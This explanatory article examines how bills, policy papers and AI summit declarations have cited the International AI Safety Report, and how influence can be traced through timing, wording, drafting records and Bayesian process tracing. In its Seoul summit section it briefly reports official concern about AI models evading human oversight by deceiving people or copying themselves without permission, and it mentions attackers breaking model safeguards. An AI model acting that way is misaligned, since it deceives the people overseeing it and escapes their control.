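# How laws and official policy documents have used the International AI Safety Report

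## What the International AI Safety Report is and who produces it

The International AI Safety Report is a periodic review of scientific research on general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks and includes the models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and how well known methods manage those risks. The UK government commissioned the report, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it. About 30 national governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have nominated experts to advise on its content. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

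The Report is written for policymakers, and some of them have cited it in bills, parliamentary debates and national policy papers. These mentions are easy to find, but it is much harder to establish whether the Report changed the texts that contain them. That depends partly on what lawmakers can get from a document that makes no recommendations, and partly on how much the governments that cite it helped produce it.

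### Origin and editions

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its mandate comes from the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair dated 2 November. In it, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work and promised to supply a secretariat. The statement limited the Report to summarising existing research, without producing new material, and ruled out policy or regulatory recommendations. Both limits have held since. The Report was meant to "help to inform both international and domestic policy making", but the statement did not commit any country to act on the findings.

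The Report's name has changed more than once. In a press release of 1 February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety and presented an advisory panel of 32 people. It also published rules of procedure inspired in part by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but no government approves the text of the Report.

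*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim edition written by 75 experts, came out in May 2024, in time for the AI summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributing experts and followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. The experts had stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published, OpenAI shared results showing that a new model, o3, outperformed every earlier model on several hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio therefore added a note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished their risk assessments.

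Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were introducing shorter "Key Updates" between editions because an annual schedule was too slow. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities. Leading systems could by then complete over 60% of a set of real software engineering problems, up from about 40% at the start of the year, according to a press release (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The second, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. Its press release (International AI Safety Report, 2025) said that sophisticated attackers could still break a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A bill passed in the summer of 2025 could therefore draw on the January edition but on neither update.

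Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition on 3 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. The edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. On 1 June 2026, the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) still listed only two Key Updates.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body that covers similar ground, released its own preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's press release warned that by the time evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The International AI Safety Report had been making much the same point since January 2025, so a policy paper from late 2026 that repeats the warning could have taken it from either body.

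### Who controls the content

In February 2024, UK ministers published the rules for the Report as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The rules gave the chair, Bengio, the final decision on the Report's scope, on who joined the writing group, and on the content, "including wording in the final version".

The secretariat consists of the staff who organise the Report's production. The 2026 edition lists nine people from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute when the Report began, and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat handles the administration of recruiting writers, forms the advisory panel with the governments concerned, convenes its meetings, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the chair on the choice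 of writers and on "making the report suitable for a policy audience". The chair decides both matters, as well as any point of substance on which the panel fails to agree. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), described the secretariat's contribution as "operational support".

These detailed rules applied only to the interim and January 2025 editions, and they called for a review before any later report. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues gave a shorter but similar account, stating that the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". Such rules establish who had the power to decide, but they cannot show how often the chair took the secretariat's advice.

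The UK government has close ties to the Report. Its *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither industry nor government influenced the content, but this is the commissioning government's own account. The Crown owns the text. The 2025 edition has a number in the research series of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in May 2024 the AI Safety Institute presented the interim edition as one of its own products. The UK has also agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for it. A British minister who cites the Report is therefore citing something the British government commissioned and helps to staff, although these ties do not give ministers a say over its wording.

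Other governments are involved through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. Many members are academics, but the July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* also includes an adviser in the European AI Office, a senior official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. The members' other task is to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Some citations in national policy papers may simply result from this promotion.

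Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, and the interim edition has a section headed "Differing views". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reports that 29 nations nominated a member for the second edition. The United States, which still had a nominee the previous July, did not back that edition. Press releases describe the Report as "backed by" more than 30 countries and international organisations, but this backing consists of nominating an expert who reviews drafts. Each edition carries a disclaimer that separates its content from the views of the governments that supported it, so a lawmaker cannot fairly cite a finding as the agreed position of 30 states.

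Companies and civil society groups also review drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of both full editions, and OpenAI reviewed drafts of the second. The writers decide which comments to use.

### What a lawmaker can take from it

The Report does not specify how powerful a model must be before a legal duty applies, or how large a fine should be, because it is barred from making recommendations. Opinions differ on this ban. In the 2025 edition, Bengio listed "What are sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations?" among the questions on which researchers still needed to make progress. The Report describes methods of assessing and reducing risk that "regulators can require", along with the weaknesses of each, but leaves the choice to the regulator.

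What the Report does offer is a way of dividing up the subject. All three editions sort the risks of general-purpose AI into the same three groups. Malicious use covers cases in which someone sets out to do harm with an AI system. Malfunctions are failures that cause harm although nobody intended any. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, and no single model need be at fault. The contents of each group have changed between the two full editions:

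| Group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

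The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the Report, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the general-purpose models themselves. A European text that uses the term is therefore not necessarily borrowing from the Report.

The lists in the right-hand column are shorter because Bengio and colleagues, after consultation, confined the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They did this partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN panel. Bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright no longer have their own sections, so a policy paper on AI's energy use, for example, has to rely on the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It moves open-weight models, which anyone can download and run,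 from the chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management, which also has a new section on how societies can absorb the harms that safeguards fail to prevent. Each section now sets out the main challenges for policymakers and the gaps in the evidence.

The Report also describes how strong the evidence is for different risks, which may be more useful to lawmakers than the categories. The 2025 edition treated scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms. It described the evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as only "gradually emerging". Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought serious harm could come within a few years. The 2026 edition makes finer distinctions within individual risks. It reports that AI-generated content was as effective as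 human writing at changing people's beliefs in experiments, but that documented use of AI for manipulation in the real world was not yet widespread. It also reports no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Citing the Report as evidence that AI threatens jobs without mentioning that it found no overall effect on employment is a misuse of it.

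### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" is the phrase from the Report most easily picked up in political argument. It arises because the capabilities of general-purpose AI grow quickly and sometimes in unexpected jumps, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers therefore often have to decide before much evidence is available. Bengio wrote in the 2025 edition that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible".

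In 2025, for example, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models were dangerous either, but the companies released them with additional safeguards without waiting for clearer evidence. It is still hard to judge whether this was necessary, because it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials holds back would-be attackers.

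Both sides in a dispute over regulation can quote the dilemma accurately. A bill's sponsor can cite the danger of waiting until mitigation is impossible, and an opponent can cite the danger of measures that turn out to be unnecessary. The Report does not say which mistake is more likely or would do more harm. The 2025 edition leans slightly toward early action, because it makes waiting sound much worse than acting early, which it presents as wasting some effort at most. The 2026 edition is more balanced and gives opponents of regulation slightly better material. It says that premature interventions could be "ineffective or even harmful" and that bad ones could become entrenched.

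Lawmakers can also use the dilemma to argue for laws that require companies to publish their safety plans or report incidents. In the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that the dilemma might become less severe as companies and governments built systems to warn of risks early and frameworks for managing them. Under some of these schemes, new evidence of danger triggers particular safeguards. Others require a developer to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The 2025 edition also listed how policymakers can best get access to information relevant to public safety as an open research question. A lawmaker can therefore present publishing and reporting duties as a way to get evidence sooner, and as less of a burden than stricter rules would be if the risks proved small. This argument fits the Report well, but its conclusion does not appear there.

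## How to tell whether a citation shaped a rule

Suppose a legislature requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and the bill's sponsor cites the Report in the debate. The sponsor may have taken the idea from the Report, or the requirement may already have been in the bill when an aide added the citation because the Report was a respected source. The speech could be identical in both cases, so only other evidence can show which happened. Researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades in fields such as health and immigration policy, and their methods apply fairly well to AI.

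### How governments use research

Studies of policymaking commonly distinguish three uses of research. In instrumental use, policymakers apply research directly to a policy problem. For example, drafters add a reporting duty, or change its terms, because of something they read. In conceptual use, research changes how policymakers understand a problem, which may affect their decisions much later and in ways they cannot trace. In symbolic use, policymakers cite research to justify a position they already held for other reasons. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) looked for all three uses in childhood obesity policy in New South Wales, Australia.

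These categories are a simplification. Carol Weiss's 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, which the Social Science Research Council summarises, sets out seven ways of using research. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, by Landry and colleagues, repeats a criticism that conceptual and symbolic use can become catch-all categories. This is a danger with conceptual use because almost anything a minister reads could be said to have affected their thinking. A claim of conceptual use should therefore point to something specific, such as a definition or a list of risks that changed between drafts.

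In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008), the political scientist Christina Boswell divides symbolic use into two kinds. An organisation may use expert knowledge to show that it is competent and deserves its powers (the legitimising function), or to support one side of a particular dispute (the substantiating function). Her example was the European Commission's work on immigration. National interior ministries hear quickly when an immigration policy fails, but the Commission's officials were far from the effects of their policies, and others judged them mainly on their proposals. Boswell argued that this gave them strong reasons to value expertise as a source of authority. She chose the case because symbolic use was especially likely there, so it does not show how common such use is in general. *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), her book on the subject, argues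 more broadly that policymakers are just as likely to value research for its authority as for its help in improving policy.

Boswell expects the substantiating function to be most common where people disagree about a policy but accept that evidence should settle it. Arguments about AI regulation often meet both conditions, since supporters and opponents of a bill tend to argue about how likely the harms are. Many citations of the Report by both sides are therefore likely to be symbolic.

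A symbolic citation can still affect the law. If opponents call an incident-reporting bill alarmist, its sponsor can cite a review by nearly 100 experts, which may persuade enough wavering members to pass a bill that would otherwise have failed. The Report would then have affected whether developers must report incidents, but not what the duty requires. To show this, one would need evidence about votes, such as a member's explanation of why they changed their mind.

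### Four checks on a citation

Timing is the easiest thing to check. The interim edition came out in May 2024, so a duty in a bill from 2023 cannot have come from it. If a later version of the bill changes the duty, the date of the change is what matters. Publication dates are slightly too strict as a cut-off, because the few government officials on the Expert Advisory Panel saw drafts early. A provision written after the Report could have drawn on it, but the timing is only weak evidence that it did, since the provision also came after everything else already published on the subject.

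The citation's location also matters. An operative provision is the part of a law that creates a duty, power, definition or penalty. If one cites the Report, for instance by telling a regulator to consult it when updating a definition, the Report has a legal function and its influence on the rule is hard to dispute. The findings at the start of a US bill and the recitals at the start of an EU law give reasons but impose no duties. A citation there shows that the drafters knew of the Report by the time they finished the text. Committee analyses usually explain a bill that already exists, so a citation in one shows what members could read before they voted. A mention in debate shows that one member found the Report useful in an argument. Press releases are the weakest evidence, because press offices usually write them once the text is final.

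Where a citation appears also depends on the kind of research cited. In the New South Wales documents, Newson and colleagues found that officials mostly cited descriptive studies to explain how large a problem obesity was, what caused it and why it mattered. They cited studies of interventions to support their choice of programme. Much of the Report is descriptive, so it is most likely to be cited where a document explains why AI needs attention. Its chapters on risk management could support the choice of a rule, so a citation of a specific passage in them deserves more attention than a citation of the whole Report.

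A better sign of influence is a provision containing something found in the Report but in no earlier source. This test is hard to meet because the Report's mandate limits it to summarising existing research. A legislator who wants companies to test models for dangerous capabilities could have found the idea in the Report, in a paper it cites, or in a company's own safety policy. The Report is distinctive mostly in its wording and arrangement, such as the phrase "evidence dilemma" or the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. If a law sorted risks into the same three groups, with the same meanings, that would be good evidence that its drafters had used the Report, but a statement that AI is advancing quickly would be almost no evidence, because so many other people have made it.

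The fourth check is the drafting record, which includes successive versions of the text, amendments, consultation responses, minutes, and statements by the drafters. This record can show that a provision changed soon after a drafter read the Report, and sometimes why. In New South Wales, the clearest evidence came from parliamentary inquiries, where researchers presented their work to a committee that then cited it in its report. For most other documents, Newson and colleagues could not find out how officials had found the research they cited. In a few cases, the text itself made this clear. One government plan, for example, stated that Go4Fun, a healthy-weight programme, was adapted from an existing programme, and cited the research behind it. The same plan cited a 1988 study on the role of parents, but it was impossible to tell whether the study had influenced anyone or had only supported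 a point officials already wanted to make.

Newson and colleagues concluded that settling such cases may require testimony from policymakers. But a politician who says that a bill rests on the best available science has an interest in saying so. According to Boswell, officials who want legitimacy will publicise their use of research widely, and officials who want to win a dispute will publicise the parts that help them. Those who use research to do their job better have no particular reason to tell anyone. An internal email in which an official proposes a new definition after reading the Report would therefore be stronger evidence than a minister's public praise for it.

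### Weighing the evidence

Political scientists call this method process tracing. They collect evidence from within a single case and ask which explanation fits it best. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, describes four kinds of test. Failing a "hoop test" seriously weakens an explanation, but passing it helps only a little. Timing is a hoop test for the claim that the Report shaped a provision. Distinctive wording is closer to a "smoking gun" test, where passing strongly supports an explanation and failing weakens it only a little. A "straw in the wind" test gives weak evidence either way. A "doubly decisive" test gives strong evidence either way, and a complete drafting record might provide one.

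The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely one would be to find it if the explanation were true, and how likely if it were false. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability that dates from the 18th century, combines these two chances with the prior, which is the chance that one gave the explanation before seeing the evidence:

chance after the evidence = (prior × chance of the evidence if true) ÷ [(prior × chance of the evidence if true) + ((1 − prior) × chance of the evidence if false)]

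To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that before we look at any citations, there is a 20% chance that the Report shaped a particular provision. The sponsor then cites the Report in a press release. Sponsors might do this 90% of the time if the Report had shaped the provision, and 70% of the time if it had not, because they like to cite respected sources anyway. The chance that the Report shaped the provision and was cited is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, and the chance that it was cited without shaping the provision is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The press release therefore raises the chance that the Report shaped the provision from 20% to only 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.56), or about 24%.

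Suppose instead that the provision contains wording found only in the Report. Drafters influenced by the Report might copy its wording 40% of the time, while other drafters might arrive at the same words 5% of the time. Starting again from 20%, the chance that the Report influenced the provision rises to about 67%.

| Evidence | Likely if the Report shaped the provision | Likely if it did not | Chance if found, starting at 20% | Chance if missing, starting at 20% |
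|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in a press release | 90% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| Wording unique to the Report | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

The last column shows that, in this example, a press release that does not mention the Report changes the estimate more than one that does. That result depends on the assumption that sponsors nearly always advertise a report that influenced them, and Boswell's account gives some reason to doubt it. If officials who use research are indifferent to publicity, the 90% figure is too high, and a press release that omits the Report is weaker evidence against its influence.

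If both pieces of evidence are found and are independent, the chance rises to about 72%. In practice, they are often not independent. A press release may repeat the findings at the start of the bill, and a member may read from the press release in debate, which produces three citations from one decision by one aide. Bennett points out that a piece of evidence adds nothing if another wholly determines it. Counting mentions of the Report is therefore a poor measure of its influence on a law.

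Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, add that one should compare an explanation with specific rivals, because "the Report did not shape the provision" covers too many possibilities to have a clear probability. Suppose a search turns up an earlier academic paper with very similar wording. The drafters and the Report's writers could then both have borrowed from that paper. If this rival explanation raises the chance that the wording would appear without the Report's influence from 5% to 30%, the probability that the Report shaped the provision falls from 67% to 25%. The check on distinctive content therefore depends on a thorough search for earlier sources.

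Fairfield and Charman also warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary when the evidence consists of documents and interviews. One of their suggestions is to report how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another, and let readers choose their own starting probability. In the example, the unique wording is eight times as likely if the Report shaped the provision as if it did not, while the press release is only about 1.3 times as likely. A reader who started at 50% would end at 89% after the wording and at 56% after the press release. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research*, say that judging these ratios is the most important step in the reasoning. A reader can also take this step without figures, by asking how surprising a citation would be if the Report had made no difference.

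### Hidden influence and false trails

Research can influence a policy document that doesn't cite it. Newson and colleagues examined 86 obesity policy documents, 24 of which they could not find in public sources and had to request from the health ministry. Only 40 of the 86 cited research on obesity, although the officials behind many of the documents had commissioned reviews or held workshops with researchers. So if a law doesn't mention the Report, that is only modest evidence that the drafters never used it.

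Influence can also pass through another document. A governor's expert group might read the Report, adopt one of its ideas and publish recommendations, and the legislature might then cite only the expert group. This is probably common. In a 2024 presentation, Adie, the founder of the policy-citation database Overton, stressed the importance of intermediaries and noted that policymakers cite local sources. Tracing this kind of influence requires applying the four checks to both the intermediate report and the law. The probabilities of the two steps multiply, so if each is 50% likely to have carried the idea, there is a 25% chance that the idea reached the law from the Report this way.

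Influence is harder to trace through people than through documents. Someone who helped write the Report and also advised lawmakers can bring the same idea to both, as Bengio might have done when he worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two texts would then be similar even if nobody drafting the second had read the first. This counts as influence by the Report only if the adviser would have given different advice without it, which is often impossible to know. It is easier to check whether the same people or organisations were involved in both. The 2026 edition lists its contributors and reviewers, including civil society bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Forum New Zealand, and one can compare these names with lists of parliamentary witnesses and official advisers.

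Officials may also repeat a citation out of habit. Newson and colleagues found that the New South Wales documents repeatedly cited a few obesity papers for no reason they could identify, and suggested that officials may have been copying citations from earlier policy documents. If a ministry cites the Report in one strategy and repeats the sentence in the next four, the later citations are very weak evidence of what anyone read.

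### What citation databases count

Overton is a searchable index of policy documents and the sources they cite. The company says it holds more than 22 million documents from over 2,700 sources. It defines policy documents as those written mainly for or by policymakers, so the index includes publications by think tanks and international organisations as well as governments. The company collects these documents by searching the websites of selected organisations, and extracts the references automatically (Szomszor and Adie, 2022, *Overton*).

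Overton's index is poorly suited to studying legislation in some respects. Overton states in its collection rules that it does not go out of its way to track primary legislation or court cases, and that it excludes news and blog posts that are mostly announcements. The index could therefore miss some of the most important citations, those in operative provisions, and many of the least important, those in press releases. It covers reports, testimony and parliamentary transcripts better.

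Government documents also seldom cite research. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed about 17.5 million documents in Overton and found references to scholarly work in 7.7% of them. The share was 31.0% for think tanks and 4.7% for governments, and documents about law were among the least likely to cite research. Murat and colleagues could not tell how much of this was because officials ignore research, read it without citing it, or cite it in ways that Overton fails to detect. Overton detects Western styles of reference best, so it is more likely to miss citations in Chinese and Japanese documents. Its coverage is also uneven. About 62% of its documents came from six countries in August 2025, according to Overton's *How international are your sources?*

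Some counting problems are specific to the Report. According to Overton's *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment*, the system matches references to other policy documents, links to mainstream news, and scholarly works with a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. Academics wrote the Report and a government department issued it in its research series, so its citations could end up in the policy index, the scholarly index or both. The UK government has also withdrawn the 2025 edition from its own website because the Report moved to a separate one. Searching the full text of documents for the Report's name avoids some of these difficulties. Staff at the United Nations University treated such mentions separately from formal references when they used Overton to trace their own work. But the project has had several names since 2023, and a search for "International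 AI Safety Report" will miss documents that use the older ones.

Neither Overton nor the Report's secretariat appears to have published a count of the policy documents that cite the Report. Any count would also be early. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) shows that publications usually take a long time to build up policy citations, although policy documents cite reviews more often than other publications. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* (2025) reports a median delay of 183 weeks between publication and citation for 110 British articles on maternal and newborn health. The January 2025 edition will not be that old until the summer of 2028. The delay may well be shorter for a report that governments commissioned for their own use and released just before summits.

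In the same health study, researchers discarded 14 documents that cited an article only in a list of evidence that the documents' writers had excluded. A database would have counted all 14 as signs of impact. Overton advises users to treat its data as "indicators, not metrics". It is most useful for finding documents that mention the Report, but someone then has to read each citation.

### Can a report without recommendations shape law?

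The Report is barred from making policy recommendations, which affects what kind of influence it can have. Weiss observed in a 1977 article that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career bringing education research and policy together, concludes that this conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use, in which research directly guides a decision. If so, the Report loses little by leaving out recommendations. Leaving them out also allows governments that disagree about regulation to support the same review of the evidence, and legislators to cite it without endorsing someone else's programme. If the Report called for licensing of AI developers, anyone who opposed licensing would see it as a campaign document. The IPCC also avoids prescribing policy, and its findings still appear in the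 texts that governments agree at climate summits.

Critics can reply that lawmakers have to make specific decisions and pay more attention to research that helps them do so. *Use of research evidence varied*, an interview study of efforts in US states to let pharmacists prescribe some medicines on their own authority, supports this view. It found that clear recommendations and relevance to the interviewees' own state affected how much people engaged with research. On this view, a report that describes five ways of managing a risk and recommends none leaves the important choice to whoever brings a draft bill. That may be a company, a campaign group or a panel of experts with a narrower range of views than the Report's writers. Critics can add that leaving out recommendations does not make a report neutral, since its writers still decide which risks to cover, and the 2026 edition covers fewer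 than the previous one.

The pharmacist study concerned a narrow yes-or-no question, and a state could look at what had happened elsewhere. AI laws raise many questions at once, with much less experience to draw on, so recommendations might matter less while legislators are still deciding what the problem is. They probably matter more once drafting begins. The New South Wales evidence falls between the two positions. Reviews commissioned by the health ministry appeared to play an important part in developing its policies, and one was meant specifically to guide an obesity strategy. The reviews seem to have mattered because officials had asked for evidence on a decision they were about to make. The Report was written in response to a much broader request from many governments, and its publication dates follow summits more than legislative calendars.

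If the Report has changed operative provisions, its influence is most likely to appear in definitions, lists of risks, and duties to disclose information. When a bill cites the Report beside a computing threshold, a deadline or a fine, the number almost certainly came from somewhere else.

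## Summit declarations and United Nations texts

The UK commissioned the Report at an AI summit, and each edition since then has come out shortly before another summit. The declarations that close these summits are therefore where one would most expect governments to acknowledge the Report. Summit declarations impose no legal duties, so they cannot mention the Report in an operative provision. A mention can show only how closely the signatories were willing to associate themselves with the Report, which diplomats express mainly through their choice of verb.

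### Why the verb matters

The best-known dispute over such a verb was at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. Three years earlier, governments had asked the IPCC for a report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming, and the IPCC had published it that October. Many countries, notably small island states, wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The US State Department said that welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it. Because the conference works by consensus, the four countries could block the wording, and the committee dealing with the matter closed without an agreed text. In the final decision a week later, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited one another to use the information in it, which did not require them to say whether the report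 was right.

"Note" is the standard way to mention a document without taking a position on it. The UN General Assembly stated in a 2001 decision that "notes" and "takes note of" are neutral terms that express neither approval nor disapproval.

The comparison with AI is limited because governments had approved the IPCC's summary, but none has approved the text of the International AI Safety Report. Those that refused to welcome the IPCC report at Katowice were backing away from wording they had accepted two months earlier. Using a cautious verb for the AI report is therefore less of a snub.

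### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Report did not yet exist when governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so they could support the project but not endorse any findings. In its statement as chair, the UK government recorded that the countries represented had "agreed to support the development of" a report. British ministers later used a warmer word, telling the UK Parliament that all the countries attending had "welcomed" the initiative. Both accounts came from the host, and the other governments signed neither. Still, the chair's statement lists both the United States and China among the countries represented, and no later summit text records support for the Report from the UK, the US and China together.

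The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the strongest wording, in the only summit text that connects the Report with governments' domestic policies. On the first day, leaders representing ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), in which they affirmed their intention to use "assessments such as" the Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate".

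The sentence also leaves the leaders enough room that a government could ignore the Report completely without breaking its word. They affirmed an intention but made no promise, and they named the Report as one example of the assessments they had in mind. The word "respective" lets each government keep its own policy, and "where appropriate" lets each judge when the science should count. The sentence ends with a further condition, that all this should be in line with their "governance frameworks".

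The interim edition had come out only days earlier, so the leaders were describing how they planned to use the Report and can hardly have been reacting to its contents. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU, and their later laws and policies show whether they were serious about those plans.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They "note the publication" of the interim edition, resolve to work together on future reports about AI risk, and "look forward to" the final version before the next summit in France. The statement uses warmer verbs for the unwritten reports than for the published one. The choice of "note" recalls Katowice, but there is no sign that anyone in Seoul argued over the word.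 Ministers had had less than a week to read the interim edition, which could by itself explain why they did not praise it.

The UK government, which commissioned the Report, went further than the ministers had. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that the Report would "continue to underpin this shared approach to AI safety science". Someone who read only the press release would think that 27 countries had adopted the Report as their common basis, when they had only noted its publication.

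The Seoul texts also use two names for the same document. The ministers' statement and the press release use its full title at the time, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The British government's copy of the Statement of Intent uses "International AI Safety Report", so a search for one name would find only one of the two Seoul texts.

The AI Seoul Summit's ministerial text partly overlaps with the interim edition, but this is very weak evidence that the Report shaped the text. The ministers recognised that severe risks could arise if a model helped non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The interim edition also dealt with biological weapons and loss of control. However, AI companies had published safety policies on the same dangers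 in 2023, and officials must have negotiated most of the ministerial text before the interim edition came out. The ministers also did not use the Report's three groups of risks.

The most specific plan in the ministerial statement was to work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The Report's mandate prevented it from proposing such thresholds.

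### Paris

The 2025 edition was published on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (Mila, 2025) said the report would "inform discussions" at the summit. The statement signed there by 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission does not name the report (AI Action Summit, 2025).

The omission is conspicuous because the report had come out less than two weeks earlier, and many of the same governments had said in Seoul that they were looking forward to it. The signatories also acknowledged many other things. They listed UN resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's AI strategy, and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. They called science one of the three principles behind their actions, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits,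 and noted the "voluntary commitments" launched there. They even reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI, which would not hold its first meeting for another year.

The drafting record gives only limited support to the explanation that the statement omits the Report because its text was already final when the 2025 edition appeared. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the EU's member governments finished approving the statement on the evening of 6 February, eight days after the edition was published. The next day, the Council circulated the text to delegations as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025). This version does not mention the Report either, but it differs from the final one in a sentence on AI governance. It referred to work on "a mapping of existing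 areas of AI governance", while the final version takes note of discussions in international forums. Negotiators could therefore still change the wording more than a week after the 2025 edition came out.

Even so, a new reference would have been awkward to add once dozens of governments had cleared the text, so the important decision probably came earlier. The organisers had known since Seoul that the edition was due before the summit and could have left a place for it in the draft.

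A better explanation is that the summit focused on other topics, and its statement no longer covered most of the Report's subject matter. France and India, the co-chairs, organised the statement around access to AI, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. The only risks that the signatories promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The statement does not mention the work on thresholds for severe risk, which ministers in Seoul had planned to complete in time for Paris.

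The United States and the UK declined to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). The British government at first gave little explanation, according to *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* (Tech.co). A spokesperson then said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Neither government gave the statement's omission of the Report as a reason, although the UK had commissioned the Report.

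### New Delhi

The 2026 edition came out just over two weeks before governments met in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Bengio presented it at the summit, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026). The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed, does not mention the report or contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its closest reference to these subjects is a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the endorsers recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks.

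The endorsers "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers, among other things. They "recognize" a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI. These verbs are neutral, so the drafters could have added the Report to the list without committing anyone to anything.

However, everything on that list is an initiative under one of the summit's own seven themes. The endorsers mention "existing international and other initiatives" without naming any, so the UN's scientific panel is missing too. The Report's omission in New Delhi is therefore weaker evidence of what governments thought of it than its omission in Paris, where they named many outside initiatives.

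The drafting record suggests an early decision here as well. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a copy of the draft from 10 February, a week after the 2026 edition of the Report came out. The draft is almost identical to the final declaration and does not mention the Report. The covering note calls it "revised", so an earlier version could have contained a reference that a government asked to remove. It is equally possible that the declaration was a list of the summit's own products from the start.

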